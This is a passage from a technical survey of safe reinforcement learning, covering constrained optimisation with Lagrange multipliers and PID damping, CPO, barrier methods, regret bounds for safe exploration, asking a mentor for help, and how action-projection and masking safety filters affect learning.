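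The improvement in the bottom row comes from starting close to the best policy and staying close. If λ changes only slightly each round, so does the best policy, and a single policy update can keep up with it. The exponent falls from 3.5 with one policy update per round to 2.75 with two and about 2.4 with three, and it approaches 2 as the number of updates grows.

A few results match the unconstrained rate of ln(1/ε), but according to Lu and colleagues, each has a serious limitation. One requires a single constraint, coverage and nested loops, another applies only when ε is already very small, and a third depends on constants that may be unbounded.

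### What belongs to the constraint and what to the algorithm

These rates are upper limits for particular algorithms, and they don't prove that a constraint must slow optimisation down. With a single constraint, a simple search avoids the slow climb of λ. If λ must lie between 0 and 10, the learner can solve the problem for λ = 5, check the cost, and discard half the range. Ten such solves narrow the range to less than 0.01. In the coin-flip problem, four solves are enough to find that the agent takes the risky action at λ = 0.625 and avoids it at λ = 1.25. Mixing those two policies so that their average cost equals the limit gives the coin flip.

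Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues needs no more samples than an unconstrained learner, up to constant and logarithmic factors, even though it also runs a primal-dual loop. The loop runs inside an estimated model, so its extra rounds take computing time but no new data. A policy-gradient learner that collects fresh runs for each update needs new data for every oscillation. At least part of the difference between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ samples therefore comes from the choice of algorithm.

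Whatever the algorithm, the constraint itself means that the learner has to find the right trade-off between reward and safety, and that the best policy may have to choose between actions at random. Neither difficulty arises when a designer can list the forbidden actions in advance.

Finding λ by repeatedly halving its range is seldom practical with neural networks, because each step requires a full training run with a noisy result. Several constraints also require a more complicated search. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested 25 fixed values of λ, with ten runs each, and found that the best value differed between simulated tasks. Adjusting λ during training matched the best fixed value on two tasks, moving in a circle and reaching a goal, and beat it on two others, pressing buttons and pushing a box.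 They attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Their adjustable λ began at 0.001, so the agent at first trained with almost no penalty. Changing λ during training can therefore help the agent learn as well as destabilise it.

### Damping the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation using control theory. The ordinary update makes λ proportional to the sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaked. The penalty is then too high, and the cost keeps falling well below the limit while λ slowly declines.

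Their remedy, PID control, sets

λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds to a violation at once and fades with it, which damps the swings. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed, because without it λ would fall to zero when the violation ended, and the agent would return to unsafe behaviour.

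In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost swung above and below the limit throughout training under the plain update. Raising K_I a hundredfold removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the proportional term at the lower K_I damped most of the swings and kept the reward high. Across many settings of K_I, the update with the proportional term reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the plain update never reached.

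Later tests are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL*, a 2022 paper on adding the remaining budget to the state, found no significant difference between PID control and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with a version that had only proportional and integral terms. The share of training time spent in violation fell from 44.7% to 17.3% on the circle task and from 20.8% to 2.2% on the pushing task, but rose slightly on the button task, from 24.4% to 26.6%. They used a step size of 0.035 for the plain update and weights of 0.0001 for the other version, so the two differed in speed as well as damping, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from damping.

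PID control also has more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, and a poor choice can lead to many more violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied one of these settings, K_D, on two driving tasks. On the first, the violation rate was 50.6% with K_D = 1 and 99.8% with K_D = 0.001. On the second, it was at least 99.8% at every setting tried. The paper proposes a rival controller, and its PID agents earned little or no reward in these tests, so the results are better evidence of sensitivity to tuning than of what well-tuned PID control can do.

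Other recent methods change the objective. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and reports that its agents met the safety threshold on every task tested. Stooke and colleagues had noted that such a penalty damps oscillation much as the proportional term does. Yu and colleagues give the multiplier a curved objective, so its best response can lie between the extremes. Their method kept average unsafe behaviour within the limit in all six of their settings.

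### Solving a small constrained problem at each step

CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, recalculates the price λ for each update instead of letting it build up over time, so past violations don't carry over into it. Each update considers only policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood known as a trust region. Within this region, CPO approximates how reward and cost change with the policy's parameters, then takes the step that gains the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit.

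On the coin-flip problem, suppose the policy starts by choosing the risky action with probability 0.3 and can change that probability by at most 0.1 per update. With exact costs, CPO moves to 0.4 and then to 0.5, and stays there without overshooting because any further increase would break the limit.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe CPO as the first general-purpose method with a safety guarantee for each update. The guarantee is only approximate because it depends on a bound on how much two nearby policies can differ in cost. The learner also has to estimate costs from samples, and many small errors can make the policy exceed the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that each update also needs a slow search for an acceptable step length.

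Early benchmarks did not show the advantage that theory suggests. On a driving task in *Saute RL*, CPO and a plain Lagrangian method both scored 2.91, with almost the same average cost (16.8 for CPO and 16.7 for the Lagrangian method). An agent with no constraint had a cost of 19.9, so neither method made the agent much safer. *GUARD* (2023) found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. Methods based on CPO kept their reward close to the unconstrained level but behaved less safely, particularly on robots with many joints. One task in Tetteh and Fleming's tests showed the reverse pattern.

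### Staying inside the limit with a barrier

A barrier method adds a term to the objective that falls without bound as the policy approaches the limit. In the coin-flip problem, the learner could maximise

p + β log(0.5 − p),

where p is again the probability of the risky action and β sets the strength of the barrier. The maximum is at p = 0.5 − β. With β = 0.05, the agent settles on 0.45 and gives up 0.05 of reward. If it begins below the limit and takes careful steps, every policy on the way is safe on average, whereas the primal-dual loop came down to the limit from above.

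A smaller β reduces the lost reward but brings the policy closer to the limit, where learning is harder. Ni and Kamgarpour show that the number of samples needed for an accurate update grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit. An update at a distance of 0.005 therefore needs about a hundred times as many samples as one at 0.05. The steps must also be smaller, or one of them could carry the policy past the limit.

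With high probability, every policy the barrier method produces during training provably satisfies the limit on expected cost, and the last one is nearly optimal, apart from an error that depends on how well the chosen type of policy can represent the best one. The method needs about 1/ε⁶ samples to reach accuracy ε, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the best comparable primal-dual algorithm, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy multiplies the data by a million instead of ten thousand. The primal-dual algorithm relies on a simulator and the barrier method does not, so the comparison is not quite even. But a barrier method has to start with a policy that already meets the limit, and a randomly initialised neural network may not.

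## What it costs to stay safe while exploring

Like barrier methods, other methods that guarantee safety during training need some prior information, because the agent has to learn which actions are safe without trying the unsafe ones.

### What the agent must know at the start

An agent's first action in an unknown environment may be unsafe. Huang, Yang and Liang therefore consider it impossible to guarantee zero violations without prior information (*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, 2022). They assume that the agent knows a safe baseline policy, such as a rule-based controller for a car or an expert's settings for a mobile phone network. This baseline may earn little reward.

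The learner designed by Castellano and colleagues has no such baseline and initially treats every action as safe. When a step causes damage, the learner permanently bans that action in that state. It also bans any action that has led to a state where every action is already banned. On the nine-square grid, the robot would have to fall four times, once for each direction in which it can try to leave the ice, before this method banned the step onto the ice.

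The number of failures is at least limited. If the starting state has a safe action and the agent avoids banned actions whenever it can, every run that ends in damage adds at least one banned state-action pair, so the agent cannot fail more times than there are pairs. That many failures may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but not for a medical treatment.

### Widening the safe set

An agent with a safe baseline can use confidence bounds to move beyond it. Suppose the middle square of the grid is dry, but the robot knows only that the detour is safe and that the middle square might be slippery. Its limit is an average of one fall in 20 runs.

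At first the robot has to assume that every crossing ends in the pit, so it may cross on only 5% of runs. After n crossings without a fall, it can be 95% confident that the risk of falling on a crossing is at most 3/n. It may then cross on n/60 of its runs, since n/60 × 3/n = 0.05, the highest risk of a fall allowed per run.

| Crossings without a fall | Highest plausible risk | Share of runs that may cross | Average number of runs so far |
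|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 5% | 60 |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 107 |
| 15 | 20% | 25% | 165 |
| 30 | 10% | 50% | 208 |
| 60 | 5% | 100% | 250 |

With a dry middle square, the direct route is worth 7.29 from the start and the detour 5.90. The robot takes the detour about 190 times before it is allowed to cross every time, and loses about 263 in total. A rigorous method would take even longer, because it would have to account for the chance of error each time the robot rechecks its bound after a crossing.

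If the true risk were close to the limit, the robot would have to keep refining its estimate. The width of a confidence bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, and the loss per run typically shrinks at the same rate. The total loss therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

Algorithms for safe exploration combine pessimistic estimates of cost with optimistic estimates of reward, because an agent that was pessimistic about both might never explore. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adds that the agent sometimes has to gather data where it expects little reward. If it only seeks reward, the set of policies known to be safe may never grow to include the best one.

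### Limits on expected cost

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this combination to whole policies. The agent acts in K runs of L steps each, with a limit d on the expected cost of each run. It isn't given the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it is given one policy whose expected cost c₀ is below d.

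The agent first repeats the known policy until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. By then, other policies also pass the pessimistic test. Before each subsequent run, the agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those that pass.

With high probability, every policy it follows meets the limit on expected cost. For large K, its regret against the best safe policy is at most of the order of

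L³√(S³AK) / (d − c₀),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Earlier algorithms had a regret of order L²√(S³AK), but their total violation grew at the same rate. Eliminating the violations therefore multiplies the regret bound by L/(d − c₀). For runs of 10 steps with a limit of 2, the factor is 10 if the known policy costs 1 and 100 if it costs 1.9.

This ratio uses the margin of the policy the agent knows, whereas the similar ratio in the bounds on the returned policy used the margin of the safest possible policy. A much safer policy may therefore exist without improving this bound.

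The factor arises because the best safe policy may fail the pessimistic test. The proof replaces that policy with a mixture that follows it on some runs and the known policy on the rest, using the known policy often enough to pass the test. The mixture earns less, so the algorithm has to raise its optimistic estimates to make up the difference. The smaller the known policy's margin, the more the algorithm has to raise them, and the longer the agent keeps trying policies that turn out to be mediocre.

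The length of the initial phase also depends on the margin. For margins below 1, the phase lasts at most on the order of L⁴S³A/(d − c₀)² runs, so halving the margin can quadruple its length. In each of these runs, the agent loses the full difference in value between the known policy and the best safe one.

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows c₀ but not the policy that achieves it. This agent adjusts a multiplier, as in the primal-dual method, but also tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks as training continues. Its regret is of the same order, and its total violation stays below a constant however many runs it makes. That constant grows roughly with 1/(d − c₀)², so it can be large when c₀ is close to d. Runs below the limit also offset runs above it in the total, a way of counting that Ni and Kamgarpour objected to.

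### Limits at every step

The robot could test the middle square only because its limit applied to an average. If it must avoid the pit with certainty, it can't cross that square even once. Nothing it observes on the detour can prove that the square is dry, so it takes the detour on every run and loses 1.39 each time, even though the square is safe.

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, avoid this problem by assuming that the agent also knows which next states are possible for each state and action, though not how likely they are. They argue that every safe algorithm needs this knowledge. An agent that wrongly suspects a dangerous next state will never try an action that may be the best one, and one that overlooks a dangerous next state may end up in it.

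The agent knows at least one set of safe routes from the start. It has to learn the safety cost of each transition from noisy measurements, and this cost must stay below a fixed limit at every step. The cost is a linear function of m known features, so measuring one transition provides information about others.

The agent first gathers data on the known routes. It then works backwards from the last step of a run to find which actions are allowed. An action is allowed only if, for every possible next state, the pessimistic estimate of its cost is within the limit and that next state is also safe.

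This coupling between steps can delay learning. Even when the agent has a precise estimate showing that an action is safe now, it may be unable to take it because it hasn't yet found a safe way to continue. The algorithm therefore adds bonuses to its reward estimates based on uncertainty about earlier and later steps as well as the current one.

A further assumption, star convexity, lets the agent move gradually from actions it knows are safe to untested ones. Suppose a doctor knows that a dose of 10 mg is safe, and that every extra milligram adds a fixed but unknown amount to a side effect. A dose of 11 mg may be safe even under the worst plausible rate. Measuring its effect narrows the estimate, which may then justify 13 mg, and so on. If the only other tablet contains 50 mg, the doctor can learn nothing about the rate from 10 mg doses and can never justify the larger one, even if it is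 safe and works better. Limits on average cost don't need this assumption, because the agent can always try something new on a small share of runs.

Shi and colleagues also assume that actions with similar features have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. Otherwise, an agent that had certified as safe an action very close to the best one could still earn much less reward.

Under these assumptions, the agent respects the limit at every step of every run with high probability. This is weaker than certainty, because the agent estimates the costs from noisy measurements. Its regret against the best safe policy is at most of the order of

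m^1.5 L³√K / Δ_c.

Δ_c is the gap between the limit and the highest cost on the known safe routes, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary across an action's possible outcomes. Without a constraint, the corresponding bound is mL²√K.

The paper also proves that for any safe algorithm there are problems on which the regret is at least the larger of mL√K/(16√2) and L/(24Δ_c²), provided that K is large enough. It correctly concludes that regret must depend on Δ_c, but the lower bound allows a much smaller penalty than the one in the upper bound. The lower bound's safety term, L/(24Δ_c²), does not grow with the number of runs, whereas the algorithm's upper bound divides the entire growing term by Δ_c.

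For example, with 5 features, runs of 10 steps and Δ_c = 0.01, the safety term in the lower bound is about 4,200. The ordinary learning term exceeds it after about 3.6 million runs. In the upper bound, the factor of 100 from Δ_c remains no matter how many runs there are.

### Never falling far behind a baseline

In a simpler problem, caution is known to cause only a one-time loss. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. It repeatedly chooses between a default with average reward μ₀ and A alternatives with unknown rewards. At every moment, its total reward so far must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned.

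The company can build up a surplus with the default and use it to try alternatives. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it needs an average of 0.45 per round to meet the constraint, so each round with the default adds 0.05 to the surplus. One round with an alternative that earns nothing uses up 0.45, the surplus from nine rounds with the default.

An obvious strategy is for the company to play the default until its savings cover the worst total loss that an ordinary learning algorithm could cause, and then run that algorithm freely. Wu and colleagues show that this can multiply the regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

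Their own algorithm alternates between the two. It tries the alternative with the highest plausible reward whenever a pessimistic estimate of its savings allows this, and plays the default otherwise. After T rounds, its regret is at most of the order of

√(AT) + A/(αμ₀),

up to logarithmic factors. The term √(AT) is the usual cost of learning, and the constraint adds only A/(αμ₀), which barely grows with T. The algorithm doesn't have to finish saving before it starts to learn, and what it learns soon makes further saving unnecessary.

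Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same two terms, so in the worst case no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The bound holds even if the company has to meet the constraint only in the final round. The penalty can be much smaller when the default is close to the best choice and the alternatives are clearly worse, because the algorithm then rules out the alternatives quickly and loses little while playing the default.

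Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm in a simulation where the default earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With α = 0.1, its average regret eventually came close to that of an ordinary learner. But the result depends on rewards following fixed distributions. If an adversary chooses the rewards, the penalty in the proven bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead, and they leave open whether this is avoidable.

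A bandit has no states, so a bad choice never affects later rounds. In the bounds for full decision problems by Liu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, the safety requirement multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. Neither bound proves that the multiplication is necessary, so better algorithms might reduce the extra regret to a one-time addition, as in bandits.

### Exploring before the reward is known

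Huang and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their agent explores without any reward signal and must keep the expected cost of each run within a limit d. It then receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. An engineer might want this if the same robot will later perform many tasks.

They scale costs so that the total for a run never exceeds 1. With no constraint, their algorithm needs about LS²A/ε² runs to come within ε of the optimum, which matches the best earlier result. If only the exploration has to be safe, the number becomes

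(LS²A / ζ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where ζ is the feasibility margin and κ is the margin of the known baseline policy. The agent therefore needs more runs by a factor of 1/ζ², plus a one-off amount that depends on the baseline but not on ε.

"Nearly no additional" therefore means that the number of runs grows in the same way with ε, S, A and L, though the number itself may be larger. If the limit is 0.1 and the safest policy has no cost, ζ is 0.1 and the bound is at least 100 times as large. If the final policy must also satisfy a new constraint with an equally small margin, the bound grows by another factor of 100. At least some of this increase comes from requiring strict feasibility, which also makes a learner with a simulator need more samples.

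The result depends heavily on what counts as safe. Because the limit is on expected cost, the agent can follow a dangerous policy on a small share of its runs and the baseline on the rest. If the dangerous policy always has a cost of 1, the baseline has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.1, the agent can use the dangerous policy on one run in ten. It then collects the same data as an unconstrained agent, but ten times more slowly. An agent required to avoid danger at every step could not collect this data.

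Measuring sample complexity also makes the penalty for safe exploration look smaller. Sample complexity excludes lost reward, so the time that the agent spends on a mediocre baseline counts only as delay.

### Results from 2026

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves a regret bound for problems with continuous states and actions, such as driving a small race car. When the agent risks exceeding its cost budget, a safe policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data takes over.

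The agent could end up relying on the safe policy forever. To prevent this, the method trains the current policy in a learned model of the environment, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid the takeover whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for poorly predicted transitions encourages it both to explore and to widen the safe set.

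Earlier methods of this kind widened the safe set first and only then pursued reward. Their guarantees covered the final policy and allowed arbitrarily low reward until then. The new theorem bounds the total reward lost over N runs on the order of Γ^3.5 √N, and every run meets the limit on expected cost with high probability. Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment's dynamics from its observations. The average loss per run is guaranteed to shrink only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which requires very smooth dynamics.

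The theorem also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct, and that from every state the safe policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. These conditions are hard to check on a real machine. Still, the method worked on a physical race car that had to reach a goal behind three obstacles. Over five training runs, it roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

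*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* extends guarantees of this kind to agents with several competing goals. The agent knows a safe policy and its expected cost. Before each run, it chooses at random between that policy and a new one. If the limit on expected cost is 2, the safe policy costs 1 and the new policy might cost as much as 5, the agent chooses the safe policy with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. As its estimates improve, it can choose the new policy more often.

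With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit for every run, and the gap between the final policy and the best safe one shrinks as 1/√T over T runs. But that expected cost is averaged over the coin toss, so on the quarter of runs that use the new policy, it may be as high as 5.

The bound on the gap contains the factor (n/margin)², where n is the number of steps the limit covers and the margin is the known policy's. If the limit covers a whole run of 10 steps and the margin is 1, the factor is 100. A version of the algorithm explores only once and then computes a policy for any trade-off between the goals. Its bound contains the same factor.

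### When one mistake ends everything

All of these results apply to settings where the agent can continue after a bad run. In a bandit, a bad round doesn't affect the next one, and in the other problems the environment resets. An agent that gets only one run may make a mistake it can never undo.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room with no reward and no exit. The agent cannot tell which is which without opening one. If both arrangements are equally likely, its expected regret after T steps is at least about T/2, whatever it does. Regret normally grows more slowly than T because the agent learns from its mistakes and recovers, but here it cannot recover from opening the wrong door.

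Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such rooms traps and points out that they make it impossible to achieve regret that grows more slowly than T, even when the agent knows it is in one of a few possible environments. Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that no mistake is fatal or by accepting many fatal mistakes during training.

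A weaker goal is asymptotic optimality, which requires only that an agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in the locked room meets this standard, because no action there is better than any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this goal is dangerous.

One theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. It assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. An agent that can't destroy itself counts here as "incapacitated", because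 an agent with normal abilities in the real world always has some way to do so.

The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tried one 50 times and then never again. Its observations would be consistent with an environment in which a 51st attempt leads to maximum reward forever. The agent would not be optimal in that environment, so it has to make the 51st attempt, and the same argument applies to every later one. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

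The theorem applies only to agents that do not rule out any computable environment. A Bayesian agent, which weighs the possible environments by their probability, can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always earns a reward of 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 forever after, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes.

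At the first step, there is a 25% chance that the unknown action already works. Trying it once gives an average reward of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and it fails, the chance that it will ever work has fallen to about 1%, and the agent does better by never trying it again, though it may then miss a permanent reward of 1. An agent that never stops exploring would find that reward, but in a dangerous environment it would also eventually take an action that destroys it.

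### Asking for help

Another way to stay safe is to let someone else make the risky decisions. Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an adviser. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent stays safe by taking an action in a state only after it has seen the adviser take that action there. The agent's total regret stays finite if the adviser avoids the traps and always has some chance of choosing the best action, even if it usually chooses a worse one.

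This works when there are few enough states for the agent to see the adviser act in each of them, but in larger environments the agent may never encounter the same situation twice. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that hands control to its mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

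They also consider a mentor who lets the agent act but vetoes dangerous actions, which would interfere less. They prefer this if the mentor can recognise danger, but doubt that mentors always can. A human may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because it would never occur to them, and may not recognise the danger when a machine attempts it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examine how often an agent has to ask for help in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Each round carries some chance of catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise its probability of surviving every round, which is the product of its chances in each one. This is far more demanding than an ordinary learning problem. If R is the sum of the small risks taken over all rounds, the probability of survival is roughly e^(−R). An ordinary guarantee might let total errors grow as √T over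 T rounds, so the average error becomes tiny. But if those errors were risks of catastrophe, R would be 100 after 10,000 rounds, and the agent would almost certainly not survive.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do when some mistakes are irreparable. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is because the mentor's behaviour may follow no pattern, in which case the answer to one question doesn't help with the next. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the absence of catastrophic risk, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret against the mentor and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

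*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must earn reward as well as survive, in environments with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average regret and the share of steps at which it asks for help both approach zero. The guarantee requires that advice given in one situation carries over to similar ones, so that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar.

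## What the agent learns when its actions are overridden

When a mentor takes over or a safety filter changes an action, the agent gains experience of actions it did not choose. With a filter, the agent can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the result, depending on how the filter changes actions and which action the learning algorithm records.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose an agent can set a cart's velocity to anything from −2 to 2, but only velocities from −1 to 1 are safe in the current state. The agent's policy outputs 1.6.

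| Filter | What the cart does | What the filter has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | moves at 0.8, after rescaling | the whole set of safe actions |
| Replacement | stops, or moves at a random safe velocity | one safe action, or a way to draw safe actions at random |
| Projection | moves at 1 | the safe action nearest to the agent's choice |

All three filters need a conservative test of whether an action is safe in a given state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) bases this test on a model of the environment that covers every disturbance the agent might meet.

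To mask discrete actions, the filter must check every action, set the probability of each unsafe one to zero, and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the agent's whole range to fit the safe one. If both ranges are centred on zero and the safe one is half as wide, an action of 1.6 becomes 0.8. Their method requires the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so it excludes some safe actions when the true safe set has another shape.

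Replacement is the easiest method to build for continuous actions, and it needs only one fallback action, such as braking. Projection solves a small optimisation problem that requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which a list of unrelated actions may not have. Krasowski and colleagues also found that small numerical errors could leave the problem with no solution, so projection needs a fallback too.

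The filters differ in which actions the agent ends up trying. If an untrained agent picks velocities evenly between −2 and 2, half of its choices are unsafe. Projection then runs the cart at 1 or −1 on half of all steps, while a braking fallback stops it on those steps. Masking and random replacement spread the cart's velocities evenly over the safe range.

### The action chosen or the action executed

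On the nine-square grid, suppose the robot beside the ice chooses right and the filter moves it up instead. If it then follows the detour, the result is worth 6.56. The learner has to decide whether to record this result against "right" or "up". Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of record, all of which contain the state that the robot actually reached:

| Record | Action stored | What the robot learns on the grid |
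|---|---|---|
| Naive | the one chosen | right is worth 6.56, the same as up |
| Override penalty | the one chosen, with a penalty | right is worth less than up |
| Safe action | the one executed | up is worth 6.56, and nothing about right |
| Both | each of them, with the penalty on the chosen one | up is worth 6.56 and right is worth less |

Storing only the executed action can leave a false estimate in place forever. If the robot's initial estimate for "right" is 10, the robot keeps choosing right from that square and the filter keeps overriding it, so no experience corrects the estimate. Q-learning updates each estimate using the best estimate at the next state, so the error also spreads back to the start, which is valued at 9 instead of 5.90. With masking, the learner can avoid this by using the best estimate among only the safe actions at the next state.

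Sources disagree on whether to store the action the agent chose or the one executed in its place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training value estimates on the executed action, because otherwise the learner credits outcomes to actions that never happened. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) write in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data produced by their current policy, must store the chosen action, while off-policy algorithms, which can learn from other policies' data, may store either.

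The on-policy requirement comes from how these algorithms weight their data. Suppose the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.1 and "right" with probability 0.9, but the filter moves the robot up every time. If the learner stores executed actions, "up" appears in the data ten times as often as the policy chooses it, so the updates for that action add up to ten times what they should. Storing the chosen action avoids this. The textbook's objection then matters less, because the estimate for "right" consistently measures something different, the value of choosing "right" while the filter is running.

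### A comparison on a simulated drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained it with five standard algorithms, with ten random seeds each. Every filter prevented all violations, but the unfiltered agents still violated the constraint after training converged.

With the naive record, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it overrode the agent less often than projection did. Adding an override penalty, even a constant one, improved both replacement and projection, raising their average reward above that of the unfiltered agents. Storing the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because a replacement action is usually further from anything the policy would have chosen. The harm was clearest with PPO, an on-policy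 algorithm.

The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. The safe states surround the hovering point, so a penalty that keeps the drone away from the limits also pushes it towards its goal. Projection is at a disadvantage here because it takes the drone to the edge of the safe states, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step. After a few unsafe choices in a row, the drone had almost no room to manoeuvre. Masking was limited by its box-shaped safe sets and did better on the simpler task of balancing a pendulum.

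### When different choices have the same result

Projection can also keep the agent from learning which way to change its choice. Suppose the cart's best velocity is 0.6, and its reward at velocity v is −(v − 0.6)². The filter projects every choice above 1 to 1.

| Velocity chosen | Reward without a filter | Reward with projection | Slope of the reward with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.4 |
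| 1.2 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1.6 | −1.00 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −1.96 | −0.16 | 0 |

Without the filter, an agent that chose 1.6 would earn more reward as it slowed down, and would gradually move to 0.6. With the filter, all choices above 1 earn the same reward, so an agent that follows the slope of the reward stays at 1.6. The cart moves at 1 and loses 0.16 at every step, even though 0.6 is safe.

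Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It does no harm if the best velocity is 1.8, because the best safe velocity is then 1, and the filter already changes the agent's choice of 1.6 to 1. The agent loses reward only when the best safe action is not at the limit the filter enforces.

When an action consists of several numbers, such as speed and steering angle, projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the limit, so the agent can still learn to move along the limit. Where two limits meet, it can lose the gradient in both directions.

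Replacement also creates a flat region, because every unsafe choice leads to the same fallback or the same random draw. Masking avoids this problem, since the agent's choice always affects what happens.

### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues study this effect in actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of the actor's actions. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate. An engineer can attach a projection filter to such a system in two ways.

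One approach is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic then scores the chosen action, 1.6, and has to learn from data what the filter does to it. A perfect critic would give every action above 1 the same score, leaving the actor no gradient to follow, but a real critic's errors can leave enough of a gradient for the actor to return to the safe range.

The other is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then scores only executed actions. At a velocity of 1 it has a useful slope of −0.8, which correctly indicates that the cart should slow down. To reach the actor, though, this slope has to pass back through the filter by the chain rule:

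slope for the actor = (change in executed velocity per unit of chosen velocity) × (change in value per unit of executed velocity) = 0 × (−0.8) = 0.

The first factor is zero for any choice above 1, however good or bad the critic is. For actions with several components, this factor is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. Projection makes this matrix rank-deficient, meaning that it maps at least one direction to zero.

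Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable value is the same whether the filter sits before or after the point where the action enters the environment. For some algorithms, training is identical too. A2C is one example, because its policy chooses actions at random and its critic scores states instead of actions. Random choices also make aliasing less severe. A policy that picks velocities around 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 chooses a velocity below 1 about 2% of the time, and can learn from the better result.

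The difference matters for deterministic policies. Markgraf and colleagues trained these with the TD3 algorithm on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, hovering a quadrotor, managing a building's heating, and steering to a goal around obstacles. Treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results on every task except the pendulum, where putting it inside the policy did slightly better. Several training runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

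### Restoring the slope

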